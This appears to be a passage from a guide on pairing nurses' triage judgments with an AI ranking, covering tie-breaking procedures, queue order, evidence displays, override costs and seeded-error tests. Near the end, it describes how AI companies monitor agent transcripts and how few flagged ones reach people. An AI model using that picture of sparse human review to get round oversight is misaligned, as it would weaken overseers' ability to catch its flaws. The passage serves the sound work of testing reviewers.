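The first three nurses follow the AI to very different degrees but are almost equally accurate. Nurse B does much better by telling right advice from wrong. Changing the order of exposure seems mainly to move people among the first three rows, and other changes in presentation may do no more. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that the presentations it tested changed how often people followed an AI's advice, but not how well they distinguished correct advice from flawed.

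This is the main argument for using a procedure, rather than the reviewer, to combine the judgments. If most nurses can't learn to do what nurse B does, the ward may do better if they never have to judge the AI's advice.

### Letting a second person break ties

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a procedure of this kind, which it calls a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's advice, breaks the tie.

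If both people have the same accuracy, the procedure's accuracy is

h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

On the ward, the nurse and the AI are both right in 63.8% of cases (0.75 × 0.85). Only the nurse is right in 11.3%, and only the AI in 21.3%. The second nurse supports whichever was right in three quarters of these cases, which adds 8.4% and 15.9%. The final decision is therefore right in 88% of cases, compared with 81% for the nurse who saw the AI's advice and took half of the right advice and 40% of the wrong. The ward needs the second nurse in the 32.5% of cases where only the nurse or only the AI is right.

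Berger and colleagues tested the idea on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 yes/no decisions. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting rearrest. For each case, the researchers calculated what the procedure would have decided with every possible pair of people who had judged it without AI. They then compared these results with the decisions of people who had received the AI's advice.

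The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). It found more of the true positives, such as actual cancers, in every dataset, but was better at clearing the negatives in only half. In four of the datasets, some people had also received explanations with the advice. The procedure beat explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons and did worse in three. All three losses came from spotting fake hotel reviews, where people were barely better than chance, so the tie-breaker could add little.

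These are calculations from old data, and nobody ran the procedure live. A second nurse called only for disagreements will know that the case is difficult, which the people in the datasets did not know. The ward should at least not tell the second nurse which answer came from the AI.

### When the errors are not independent

The figure of 0.88 assumes that the errors in the three judgments are unrelated. If the first nurse and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, they will agree on wrong answers and nobody will call the second nurse. With unrelated errors, this happens to about 4 patients in 100. If the first nurse makes every mistake that the AI makes, it happens to 15 in 100, and the procedure can't beat the AI's accuracy of 0.85 however good the second nurse is.

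The two nurses may also make the same mistakes. If the second always gives the same answer as the first, every tie goes to the first nurse and accuracy falls back to 0.75.

In the datasets, the AI's errors overlapped with people's. The tie-breaker supported the AI 71% of the time when the AI was right and the first person wrong, but rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong and the first person right. These figures would have been about the same if errors were unrelated and people equally able, so the cases the AI got wrong seem to have been hard for people too. With these rates in place of 75%, the ward's accuracy would be 0.84, which is better than the 0.80 of a nurse who always keeps their first answers but slightly worse than the AI alone.

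When shown the AI's advice, people who had initially disagreed with it adopted its answer only 34% of the time when it was right, but rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. Compared with showing people the advice, the tie-breaking procedure was 10.4 points more accurate on cases the AI got right and 11.9 points less accurate on cases it got wrong. The procedure was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

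This matters a lot to a ward that employs the nurse mainly to catch the AI's rare, dangerous mistakes. Breaking ties could raise the ward's average accuracy but also let more of those mistakes through. Berger and colleagues' accuracy figures count every error equally, but sending an urgent patient to the back of the queue is far worse than visiting a stable one early.

### Rules that need no second nurse

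The baseline could break the tie instead. For example, when the nurse and the AI disagree, the ward could treat any patient with a NEWS2 score of 5 or more as urgent. In the worked example, the procedure beats the AI alone only if the tie-breaker is right in more than 65% of disagreements. If the baseline is right 70% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the others, the accuracy is 0.865, with no second nurse to pay. But a baseline that shares inputs with the AI will tend to agree with the AI over the nurse. If it always does, the nurse's judgment never affects the outcome. No study seems to have tested a deterministic tie-breaker, and a ward could do so cheaply on its past cases.

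If the nurse and the AI give urgency scores instead of yes/no answers, a formula can average the two, using the weights worked out earlier. But fixed weights count the nurse's score too little when the nurse sees unmistakable signs at the bedside. The ward could let the nurse mark these patients when entering the score, and use different weights for them. The nurse should do this before seeing the AI score, because afterwards the nurse could use the mark to reject unwelcome advice.

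### Giving each case to the AI or the reviewer

A ward could also have either the AI or the reviewer judge each case, instead of both. The radiology experiment described earlier concluded that this was better for most cases.

In a *Radiology* editorial, summarized in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol argue more broadly for separating the work of AI and radiologists. They think radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves", and propose three arrangements. The AI can do an early task, such as preparing the patient's history, before the radiologist interprets the scan. The radiologist can go first and leave the report to the AI. Or the hospital can divide the cases, with the AI clearing normal scans alone and passing abnormal ones on. In the first two, the AI and the radiologist do different tasks,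 so having the AI go first doesn't mean showing the radiologist its diagnosis. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programs to test their proposal.

To divide cases well, a hospital has to know where people do better than the AI. Trying every possible division would take too many experiments. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a way to use one set of data to predict the results, and tested it on fact-checking.

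They first showed 1,501 people statements along with an AI's probability that each was true, and measured how often people were right at each probability. When the AI gave 50%, people were right 62% of the time, while the AI could do no better than chance. But when the AI gave less than 33% or more than 69%, people would have been more accurate if they had followed it. The best division was therefore to let the AI decide the statements it was confident about and give people the rest.

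The designer can use the same curve to predict the accuracy of other procedures if they know how often the AI gives each probability, and if people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. A second experiment tested these predictions with new participants. In the last column, statements the AI decided count as taking no time.

| Who decides | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Human time per statement |
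|---|---|---|---|
| People, without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without AI | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with the AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time. Dividing the statements between the AI and people was more accurate than either the AI alone or people with its advice, and took less than half the human time. Once the AI had taken the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability for the rest raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could be chance. This makes sense, because its probabilities were least informative for those cases. An ideal statistical combination of the AI's probabilities and people's answers would have been right 75.3% of the time, so a better formula could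 have added little.

The predictions were close, although people working without AI did 1.6 points better than expected. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that statements the AI was confident about were also easier for people.

The experiment used GPT-4o, from 2024. The researchers used their curve to predict results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. On its own, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86.4% of the time. The best division would give people 13.9% of the statements and reach 86.7% accuracy. Letting people make every decision with the AI's probability in view would reach only 83.0%. On this task, then, a better AI left people with little to add and increased the accuracy lost by giving them the last word.

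Neither result transfers directly to a ward. The participants were amateurs checking facts, whereas a nurse can examine the patient and learn things that aren't in any model's inputs. The method also depends on the AI's probabilities being accurate, and a hospital can check that only if it knows what happened to patients nobody selected. Above all, if cases are divided by the AI's confidence, no person sees its confident mistakes. The NEWS2 safeguard suggested earlier could catch some of these, because it sends staff to high-scoring patients even when the AI is confident they can wait.

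### Time and staff

Asking reviewers for their own judgment first may add less time than managers fear. Doctors in Everett and colleagues' study took an average of 631 seconds per case when they saw the AI first and 688 when they saw it second, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the procedure, the average for seeing the AI second rose to 723 seconds, about 15% longer than with the AI first. Radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study spent about the same time in both orders, probably in part because they rarely revised their answers.

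Breaking ties takes more human judgments. Across Berger and colleagues' datasets, people and the AI disagreed, and so needed a second person, in about a third of cases (22% to 49%, depending on the task). Tie-breaking improved on showing people the advice by a pooled 4.45 points, which works out to roughly seven extra judgments for each extra correct decision. Compared with using the AI alone, each extra correct decision takes many more judgments. In the ward example with unrelated errors, the two nurses make about 132 judgments per 100 patients and get three more patients right than the AI would have.

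The second nurse's ability affects the result. In the datasets, people of average ability did 9.7 points better than with AI advice when a high performer broke the ties, and 3.3 points worse when a low performer did. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest saving senior staff for this role, since they would see only the disputed cases.

On a ward, the second nurse also has to be available. If the nurse and the AI disagree about bed 11 at three in the morning, the only senior nurse may be busy with another patient for an hour. The ward needs a rule for the meantime, and the safer one is to treat the patient as urgent until someone breaks the tie. But with a tie rate near one in three, that rule could fill the top of the queue with disputed cases, so the ward should estimate how many to expect on a busy night before adopting it.

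## Laying out the two rankings on the screen

If the nurse will see both rankings, either immediately or after entering a first score, somebody still has to choose which patient appears at the top, how many patients the AI suggests, what appears beside each rank, how much effort it takes to disagree, and how to mark a patient like the one in bed 11.

No study below showed people an AI ranking next to a deterministic baseline, so all the evidence is by analogy. The closest study followed security analysts handling real alerts. The evidence on how many patients to put forward is the most remote, because it is purely mathematical.

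### Which ranking sorts the queue

An item's position affects how much attention it gets, even when the order means nothing. The National Bureau of Economic Research emails economists a weekly list of new papers in effectively random order. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, in *It's Good to Be First*, found that readers were about 30% more likely to view, download and later cite the papers at the top. They think readers short of time skim the first few titles. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) also reports position bias in people choosing from randomly ordered lists, and finds it stronger in people than in AI agents.

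A nurse has more reason than an economist to read the whole list. But a nurse also knows that the order of a triage queue is supposed to reflect urgency, which could strengthen its influence. Removing the AI column therefore doesn't remove the AI's influence if the AI still sorts the queue, as it did for the group in Bono's phishing trial that never saw a verdict.

The ward has at least four ways to sort the queue:

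| Sorted by | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI ranking | The nurse benefits from the AI's accuracy without extra effort | A patient the AI wrongly ranks low may never get a visit |
| Baseline | Anyone can check the order, and following the AI takes a visible decision | Patients whose danger NEWS2 doesn't measure start at the bottom |
| The higher of the two ranks | Neither ranking can bury a patient alone | More patients compete for the same visits |
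| Random order within broad bands | Small differences in rank stop mattering | The most urgent patient in a band may come last in it |

The AI's order isn't necessarily better than a simple rule's. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) audited an AI tool that sorts CVs for academic hiring committees, using 300 synthetic CVs, half of them relevant to the job. A committee would find 95% of the relevant CVs after reading 49% of the pile in the AI's order, compared with 95% of the pile in an arbitrary order. But sorting by length alone put all 75 of the strongest CVs first, because the language model that wrote them had made the strong ones longer.

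The researchers then generated a second set of CVs with similar lengths. The AI, trained on 24 labeled CVs, and a rule that counted mentions of the publication venues named in the job posting now both needed 48% of the CVs. No committee read these CVs, and real ones may be harder for a simple rule to sort. Still, a ward should compare the AI's order with the baseline's on its own past patients before using either to sort the queue.

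Sorting patients by the higher of their two ranks protects those whom only one ranking places near the top, but it uses up visits. Suppose staff can see 20 of 100 patients in a day. If four patients are in the top 12 of both rankings, the two top 12s contain 12 + 12 − 4 = 20 different patients, who take all the visits. Compared with sorting by the AI alone, staff miss the eight patients the AI ranks 13th to 20th and see eight from the baseline's top 12 instead (assuming the two groups don't overlap). This is worthwhile if more of the baseline's eight than the AI's eight turn out to be urgent.

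The email study's companion article in VoxEU suggests randomizing the order of such lists. A ward that shuffled its whole queue would lose the benefit of both rankings, but it could shuffle within bands such as "next hour", "this shift" and "can wait". This works best when staff can see everyone in the top band. Shuffling within bands also lets the ward measure the effect of position, because any extra attention the first patient in a band gets must be due to position or chance.

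When bands use fixed score thresholds, the number of cases in each band can shift if the model changes. Mohammadi and colleagues' tool divided CVs into four tiers this way. As the model learned from more labels, it became more confident, and the share of CVs in the two extreme tiers rose from 4% to 60%, although the order hardly changed. A ward can avoid this by sizing its top band to the number of patients staff can see.

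Urgency may not be the best thing to sort patients by, either. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) reports a simulation in which reviewers could check a fifth of an AI's answers. Sorting by the risk that an answer was wrong left about 60% of the wrong answers unchecked, compared with 80% for a random order. Sorting by that risk multiplied by how much a review could fix left about the same share unchecked as sorting by risk alone, but did better on a second measure of what remained after review (0.72 against 0.88, where lower is better). On the ward, a very ill patient whose doctor is already at the bedside may gain less from the nurse's next visit than a slightly less ill patient whom nobody has seen.

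### How many patients the AI puts forward

The AI could name one patient to see next or offer a short list. Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias analyzed this choice mathematically in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023). In their model, an algorithm ranks a set of items and shows its top few to a person, who tries to pick the best one. Here, the best item is the most urgent patient.

Errors follow the *Mallows model*, in which an order becomes less likely the more pairs it gets the wrong way round. Its probability is proportional to

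e^(−φ × number of reversed pairs)

where φ is a measure of accuracy. Take three patients, A, B and C, in true order of urgency, and an AI and a nurse who both have φ = 1.

| Order | Reversed pairs | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 48.6% |
| A, C, B | 1 | 17.9% |
| B, A, C | 1 | 17.9% |
| B, C, A | 2 | 6.6% |
| C, A, B | 2 | 6.6% |
| C, B, A | 3 | 2.4% |

Alone, the AI or the nurse puts A first 66.5% of the time (the first two rows).

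Now suppose the AI shows its top two patients, and the nurse picks between them using an order formed independently. The AI shows A and B 66.5% of the time, and the nurse prefers A to B 73.1% of the time. It shows A and C 24.5% of the time, and the nurse prefers A to C 84.4% of the time. In the remaining 9%, A is missing and the nurse can't pick correctly. The pair is therefore right

0.665 × 0.731 + 0.245 × 0.844 = 69.3%

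of the time, which is better than either alone.

The AI and the nurse can choose correctly together even when each would choose wrongly alone. Suppose A is the right choice, the AI ranks the items C, A, B, and the nurse ranks them B, A, C. If the AI shows only its top two, C and A, the nurse will pick A. Donahue and colleagues prove that, for any number of items, showing two always improves on either partner alone when the partners are equally accurate and their rankings are independent.

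This guarantee disappears if the nurse anchors on the AI's order. With full anchoring, the nurse treats the AI's order as the truth and departs from it only through random error. The nurse then picks the AI's first choice 73.1% of the time and its second choice 26.9% of the time, so the pair is right only

0.665 × 0.731 + 0.245 × 0.269 = 55.2%

of the time. Donahue and colleagues prove that a fully anchored pair always does worse than the AI alone, whatever the two accuracies and however many items the AI leaves out. Anchoring can be partial too. On the model's scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (fully anchored), the gain in this example is gone by about 0.22.

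The gain also depends on which partner is more accurate. The table gives one of them φ = 1.3 and keeps their orders independent.

| | AI alone | Nurse alone | Nurse picks from the AI's top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate | 66.5% | 66.5% | 69.3% |
| AI more accurate | 74.2% | 66.5% | 71.4% |
| Nurse more accurate | 66.5% | 74.2% | 74.3% |

When the AI is clearly better, letting the nurse choose between the AI's top two options lowers accuracy. The nurse's accuracy matters more because the nurse makes the final choice.

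The paper doesn't include a second ranking, but the model extends to one easily. Instead of the AI's top two, the screen could show the first choices of the AI and the baseline. If all three sources have φ = 1 and independent errors, the nurse would pick A 78.2% of the time. If the baseline always had the same first choice as the AI, the figure would fall to 66.5%. Showing one patient from each ranking is better than showing the AI's top two unless the baseline merely repeats the AI's choice more than about three quarters of the time.

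These calculations are about choosing one patient, but a nurse has to plan a whole shift. The model also assumes that the nurse can't go beyond the short list, which nobody should require on a ward. The most useful idea to take from it is to show the short list as an unnumbered set in random order, because numbering the patients encourages anchoring, which removes the benefit.

### Verdicts, evidence and explanations

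Beside each rank, the screen could show the AI's verdict ("urgent"), its reasons, or only the facts it found. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared these options for fact-checking. Online workers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI assistant had already searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and reached a verdict. Groups of about 72 workers saw different parts of this work.

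The main comparison covers 280 sentences on which the assistant was unsure. Its verdict was right for about 60% of them.

| What workers saw | Workers' accuracy when the AI was right | Workers' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no assistance |

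The evidence helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right but misled people when it was wrong, so it brought no clear gain overall. A verdict with a confidence score also misled people, even without the reasoning. The harm from a verdict on its own was small enough to be due to chance.

By a later round, the workers' unaided accuracy across all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and the full display with confidence scores made them less accurate. A display that helps new nurses may therefore not help them a year later, and may even hinder them.

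A ward could copy the evidence-only display by showing the laboratory results and lines from the notes that most affected the AI's score. The AI would still select this evidence, so an omission could mislead reviewers. The baseline needs no selection, since the screen can show all six NEWS2 readings and the points for each. The ward would also need to avoid listing patients in the AI's order, because a patient's position would then reveal the AI's verdict.

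Security analysts also seem readier to use an AI's evidence than its conclusions. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues spent 14 months in a university's security team and built an AI assistant that searches logs and looks up suspicious addresses to gather evidence about alerts, then drafts a report. The researchers meant to leave the decision to the analysts, but each draft also included a verdict and a recommended action.

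Six analysts used the AI assistant on 108 alerts. They kept some or all of its text in 91% of their final reports, but kept its verdict in only 67% and its recommendation in 69%. The assistant marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 involved the same kind of network tunnel, which the analysts knew was ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices.

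When the analysts disagreed with the AI, they almost always lowered its verdict. The published counts imply that they lowered it on 34 alerts, raised it on two, and accepted all 38 "benign" verdicts. Those 38 may all have been right, since most alerts are harmless. But nobody checked them independently, and in the phishing trial, the wrong AI verdicts that analysts accepted were the "not malicious" ones.

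The analysts used the assistant on only three alerts in the more than four weeks before it began attaching screenshots of the pages it had consulted, and on 105 in the two months after. The screenshots came straight from the source, whereas a language model can invent a sentence about a search result. Other things could have contributed to the increase, since there were so few analysts and the researchers worked beside them. The study measured how much the analysts used the AI's work, not whether their decisions became more accurate.

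Showing people more explanations doesn't always help. In *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), people predicted strangers' incomes or whether defendants would reoffend, with help from an AI model. GPT-4 generated explanations of how each fact about the person might have led to the model's prediction. Showing all of these explanations, whether together or one at a time, did not significantly improve accuracy. A system that chose which explanations to show, based on how earlier participants had reacted to them, improved accuracy and reduced overreliance.

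That result makes sense because GPT-4 was told to justify the prediction whether it was right or wrong, and had no information about how the model had reached it. The form of an explanation also matters. HealthManagement's *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes a 2026 study in which radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning from a language model, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

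### Accuracy figures, warning lights and probabilities

Telling reviewers how accurate the AI is overall doesn't help them find its mistakes. The phishing analysts were given that figure, and almost half of those who saw a false "not malicious" verdict still accepted it. They might have done better with a warning on the emails where the verdict was doubtful.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a display that combined ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test with a rating of its recommendation for the case at hand. The rating was the average from three language models of different families, shown as a number and a colored traffic light. Seventy-two physicians trained in using AI worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate,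 clinically significant errors. A control group saw only the recommendations.

Physicians who saw the extra display scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial of 44 physicians, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, faulty advice lowered scores by 14 points. The new display may therefore recover about half of such a loss, though the two trials used different AI models and the confidence interval is wide.

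Qazi and colleagues tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. The light seems more likely to have made the difference, because it changed from case to case while the accuracy figure stayed the same. Half of the recommendations contained planted errors, so the light had far more errors to flag than it normally would. On a ward, the models behind the light could also make the same mistakes as the AI ranking. A warning light based on the baseline would be cheaper and less likely to repeat those mistakes, but no study has tested one.

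If the screen shows a probability, the nurse also needs to know at what point to act. Suppose a missed emergency is 10 times as bad as an unnecessary visit. If p is the probability that a patient has an emergency, visiting is better when 10p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/11 (about 9%). A nurse who sees "12%" might reasonably read it as "probably fine" and skip the visit, although the patient should get one.

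Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose showing security analysts a recommendation based on this threshold. They report far lower losses, but their evaluation had no human participants. They assumed that simulated analysts would escalate alerts above 70% with a poor display and above 9% with the new one, which almost guaranteed fewer missed attacks.

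### What it costs the reviewer to disagree

Many systems let reviewers accept the AI's answer with one click but ask for a correction or a written reason when they reject it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this extra work in an experiment with 2,784 people. Each participant checked ten greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and included errors. Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, and the other half also had to type the right one.

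Those who had to type a correction rejected fewer figures. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy didn't fall (68%, compared with 66% for the others). This difference in accuracy disappeared in the researchers' regression analysis.

This result is less reassuring for triage, where a missed emergency is much worse than an unnecessary visit. If a ward requires nurses to give a written reason for overriding the AI, they may make fewer careless overrides but also accept more of the AI's mistakes. The experiment used online workers and a task with definite answers, so the size of the effect could be quite different for nurses.

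Extra work doesn't stop all disagreement. The child-welfare call screeners described earlier still overrode wrong scores when they needed a supervisor's approval to do so, but they had information of their own. The participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment had only the table and a short list of rules. They caught 82% of the errors that were simple misspellings of a number, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules.

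A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants didn't noticeably improve accuracy, and neither did starting with three wrong figures instead of three right ones. People skeptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures.

The simplest remedy is to make agreeing and disagreeing take the same effort. When the two rankings conflict, the nurse could choose a reason from the same short menu whichever ranking they follow. When the rankings agree, the nurse could accept or change the priority with one click. A queue that opens in the AI's order makes the AI's ranking easier to follow than the other one.

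### A proposed display for discordant cases

Mohammadi and colleagues' CV tool already asks committee members to take a second look when their label differs strongly from the AI's score. They can then keep or change the label. The paper doesn't test how people respond. One drawback is that only those who disagree with the AI have to look again. In the emissions experiment, this kind of extra work led people to miss errors.

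The display proposed here instead flags a patient when the AI ranking and the baseline disagree, whichever one the nurse agrees with. The design is based on the evidence above, but nobody has tested it.

Suppose the nurse can make three visits before the next round of observations. A patient is discordant if one ranking places them in its top three and the other doesn't. This rule avoids flagging large differences in rank that wouldn't change who gets a visit. The table adds a fifth patient, in bed 9, to the four on the original screen.

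| Group | Bed | AI rank | NEWS2 score | NEWS2 rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High on both | 4 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| High on both | 7 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| **Rankings differ** | 9 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| **Rankings differ** | 11 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Lower on both | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The nurse would see the group names, the bed numbers and the evidence, with the beds in random order within each group. The screen would hide the ranks until the nurse had decided. Beds 4 and 7 get two of the three visits, so the nurse would choose between beds 9 and 11 for the third.

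For these two patients, the screen would show the basis for each ranking. The patient in bed 9 scores 5 on NEWS2 for fast breathing, slightly low oxygen saturation, a fast pulse and a fever. The record also shows a chest infection, antibiotics started yesterday and improvement since the morning. The patient in bed 11 scores only 1, for a slightly fast pulse, but his blood lactate has doubled since breakfast and a note reads "not himself since lunch".

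The nurse can check that note by talking briefly with the patient in bed 11. This could settle part of the disagreement, because new confusion would raise the patient's NEWS2 score from 1 to 4. The patient in bed 9 has a NEWS2 score of 5 and still needs an urgent review by a clinician, so the nurse could call a doctor to bed 9 and go to bed 11.

The flag should be neutral, such as "rankings differ", without a red light beside either ranking. The earlier studies of second opinions suggest that a flag without evidence would make nurses follow the AI less often, whether or not it was right. Showing the evidence is meant to help them tell when the AI is right and when it is wrong, and a trial of this display should mainly measure whether it does.

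A ward also has to limit how many patients it flags. If staff can see 20 patients and the two top 20s have 14 in common, 12 patients are discordant, six from each ranking. That may be manageable, but with only five in common there would be 30. The ward could then flag only patients who are in the top 10 of one ranking and below 30th in the other.

The display puts discordant patients after the patients whom both rankings place near the top. Moving every discordant patient to the front of the queue would be a mistake, because many of them may be able to wait safely. Mohammadi and colleagues found a similar problem with a button that suggested reading next the CV the AI was least sure about. In their simulation, a committee that read 120 of the 300 CVs this way found only 22 of the 150 relevant ones. To reach 95% of the relevant CVs, or 143, it had to read at least 121 more, for a total of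 241. With randomly chosen CVs, the first 120 included about 60 relevant ones, and the minimum total was about 203.

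## Testing whether reviewers still judge independently

Nobody has tested the display proposed for discordant cases, so a ward that adopts it should test how it affects its own nurses. Changes meant to help reviewers often fail. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that the change led people to rely on AI more appropriately, five found the opposite, and six found no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 used novices, which is another reason for a ward to run its own tests.

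The tests below are in the order a ward would run them. No study seems to have checked whether a testing program like this keeps reviewers independent. Seeded errors worked in one trial with an AI-ranked queue, but that queue had no baseline column. The other evidence is by analogy.

### What a high agreement rate can't show

Suppose the ward's log shows that nurses accept the AI's priority for 95% of patients. The AI may be right about 95% of patients, with the nurses catching the rest, or the nurses may have stopped checking the AI's priorities.

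Two hypothetical nurses have each reviewed 400 ordinary patients and 40 seeded errors, which here are past cases with a known answer and a deliberately wrong AI priority.

| | Nurse C | Nurse D |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI on ordinary patients | 380 of 400 (95%) | 380 of 400 (95%) |
| Caught an urgent patient the AI ranked too low | 17 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Caught a stable patient the AI ranked too high | 16 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

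If the AI was wrong about 20 of the ordinary patients, nurse C probably caught 16 or 17 of those errors and wrongly overrode the AI three or four times. Nurse D's 20 overrides may have little to do with the AI's mistakes. A nurse who changed one priority in 20 at random would also agree with the AI 95% of the time and catch about one seeded error in 20.

A trend in agreement is just as ambiguous. The radiologists in the lung-clot study rejected fewer of the AI's findings over time, which could mean that they had learned when it was right or that they had stopped checking.

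Asking reviewers how confident they feel is also a weak test of whether they judge independently. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display for people checking an AI agent's work, which showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change.

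### Before launch: the same cases in four versions

Before the AI goes live, the ward can run the four-version experiment proposed earlier (AI ranking only, baseline only, both, or neither) on past cases with reference scores. Suppose the experiment uses 80 cases, including eight urgent patients whom the AI ranks too low and eight stable patients whom it ranks too high. If 24 nurses each see a quarter of each group (two patients) in each version, each version will produce 48 readings of patients ranked too low.

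The version with neither ranking shows how hard the cases are. If nurses working alone miss half of the urgent patients, a miss rate of 50% with the AI is no evidence that they deferred to it.

The ward should decide in advance what result would stop the launch. One reasonable rule is to stop if nurses who see both rankings miss more urgent patients than nurses who see only NEWS2, their current screen. But 48 readings per version can reveal only a large increase in missed patients, so passing the test doesn't prove that the AI is harmless.

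The results won't carry over exactly to live work. One case in five has an AI error, far more than nurses should normally see, and this may keep them alert. Working from records also prevents nurses from doing what they do best, which is noticing signs such as a patient looking gray and sweating, so the test may underestimate how many errors they would catch at the bedside.

### After launch: some cases without the AI

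Once the AI is in use, a computer can hide its ranking for a random share of patients, say one in ten. NEWS2 stays on the screen, and the AI keeps scoring these patients. The ward can then compare how often nurses' priorities match the AI's when nurses can see the ranking and when they can't.

Suppose nurses match the AI for 95% of patients when its ranking is visible. If they also match it for 93% of patients when the ranking is hidden, the nurses and the AI would mostly have reached the same answers anyway. If they match it for only 70%, the AI is changing many decisions. By the method explained below, the ward needs about 33 patients in each group to detect the 25-point difference, but about 2,200 to detect the 2-point difference.

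Neither result shows who was right, so senior clinicians have to set reference scores for some of the patients in both groups. The ward can also use these scores to track how accurate nurses are without the AI. If that accuracy falls over a year, the nurses may be losing skill, or the patients may have become harder to judge.

Patients in the hidden group also need a position in the queue that doesn't depend on the AI, such as a random place within their NEWS2 band. They should stay in the group until they leave the ward, because a nurse who saw a patient's AI rank yesterday will probably remember it today.

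If the AI helps, patients in the hidden group lose that help. The ward can avoid this by revealing the AI ranking after the nurse enters a score but before the nurse acts on it. This also gives the ward the initial scores it needs to calculate weights, although nurses may enter some of them hastily.

### Seeded errors at both ends of the queue

A useful seeded error has to look like a mistake the AI could make. For the phishing trial, Bono changed the AI's verdict on a phishing email to "not malicious" and attached the explanation from a similar harmless email. A fake Microsoft 365 message, for example, got the explanation written for a genuine one. He made ten false "not malicious" verdicts and five false "malicious" ones to draw from, so the result doesn't depend on one email that happens to be easy or hard.

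The ward needs seeded errors at both ends of the queue. False "malicious" verdicts had little effect on Bono's analysts, so a company that tested only those would have wrongly concluded that its analysts judged independently.

The ward also needs to show the same cases to some nurses without the false ranking, as Bono did with his control arm, because nurses would miss some of these patients even without it.

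For errors near the bottom of the queue, the log should record whether anyone opened the case. A nurse who runs out of time before reaching a patient hasn't judged that patient, and more staff or a different order might solve that problem. If the nurse read the record and still left the patient at the bottom, the ranking may have influenced that decision.

When software filters cases before people review them, where an error is seeded affects whether it tests the filter or the reviewers. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose reporting the share of deliberately seeded flaws that get past all review. They write that Anthropic's monitoring models flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of its AI agents' work each week, and that people read about 50 of them after automated filtering. A flaw seeded among the 100,000 would mostly test the filter, since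 only about one flagged transcript in 2,000 reaches a person. To test the reviewers, the company would have to seed the flaw among the 50 that people read.

### Keeping seeded errors harmless

A ward can test whether nurses still judge independently by giving them a short practice queue of past cases every few weeks. It must never give a real patient a false priority, and it can't use imaginary patients because nurses would find their beds empty. The drawback of a practice queue is that nurses know they are being tested.

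Seeding errors in live work is easier when reviewers work entirely on a screen, as with phishing emails or transcripts. Even then, a seeded case takes up reviewers' time and can push a real case below the cut-off. An analyst may also act on the seeded case, such as by warning the whole company about an email that nobody received.

A few precautions reduce these risks. The schedule should include extra time for the seeded cases so that they don't displace real ones. The software should intercept the reviewer's decision before it takes effect, then show the right answer. Someone on every shift should be able to identify the seeded cases and switch them off during an emergency. The organization also has to keep them out of its official records and the data developers use to retrain the AI.

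Staff should know that the program exists, but not which cases are seeded. Knowing about it may make them more careful, which is welcome, but the program will then measure the miss rate of reviewers who expect tests. Seeing the AI's mistakes may also lower their trust in it, so the feedback should explain that the error was deliberate.

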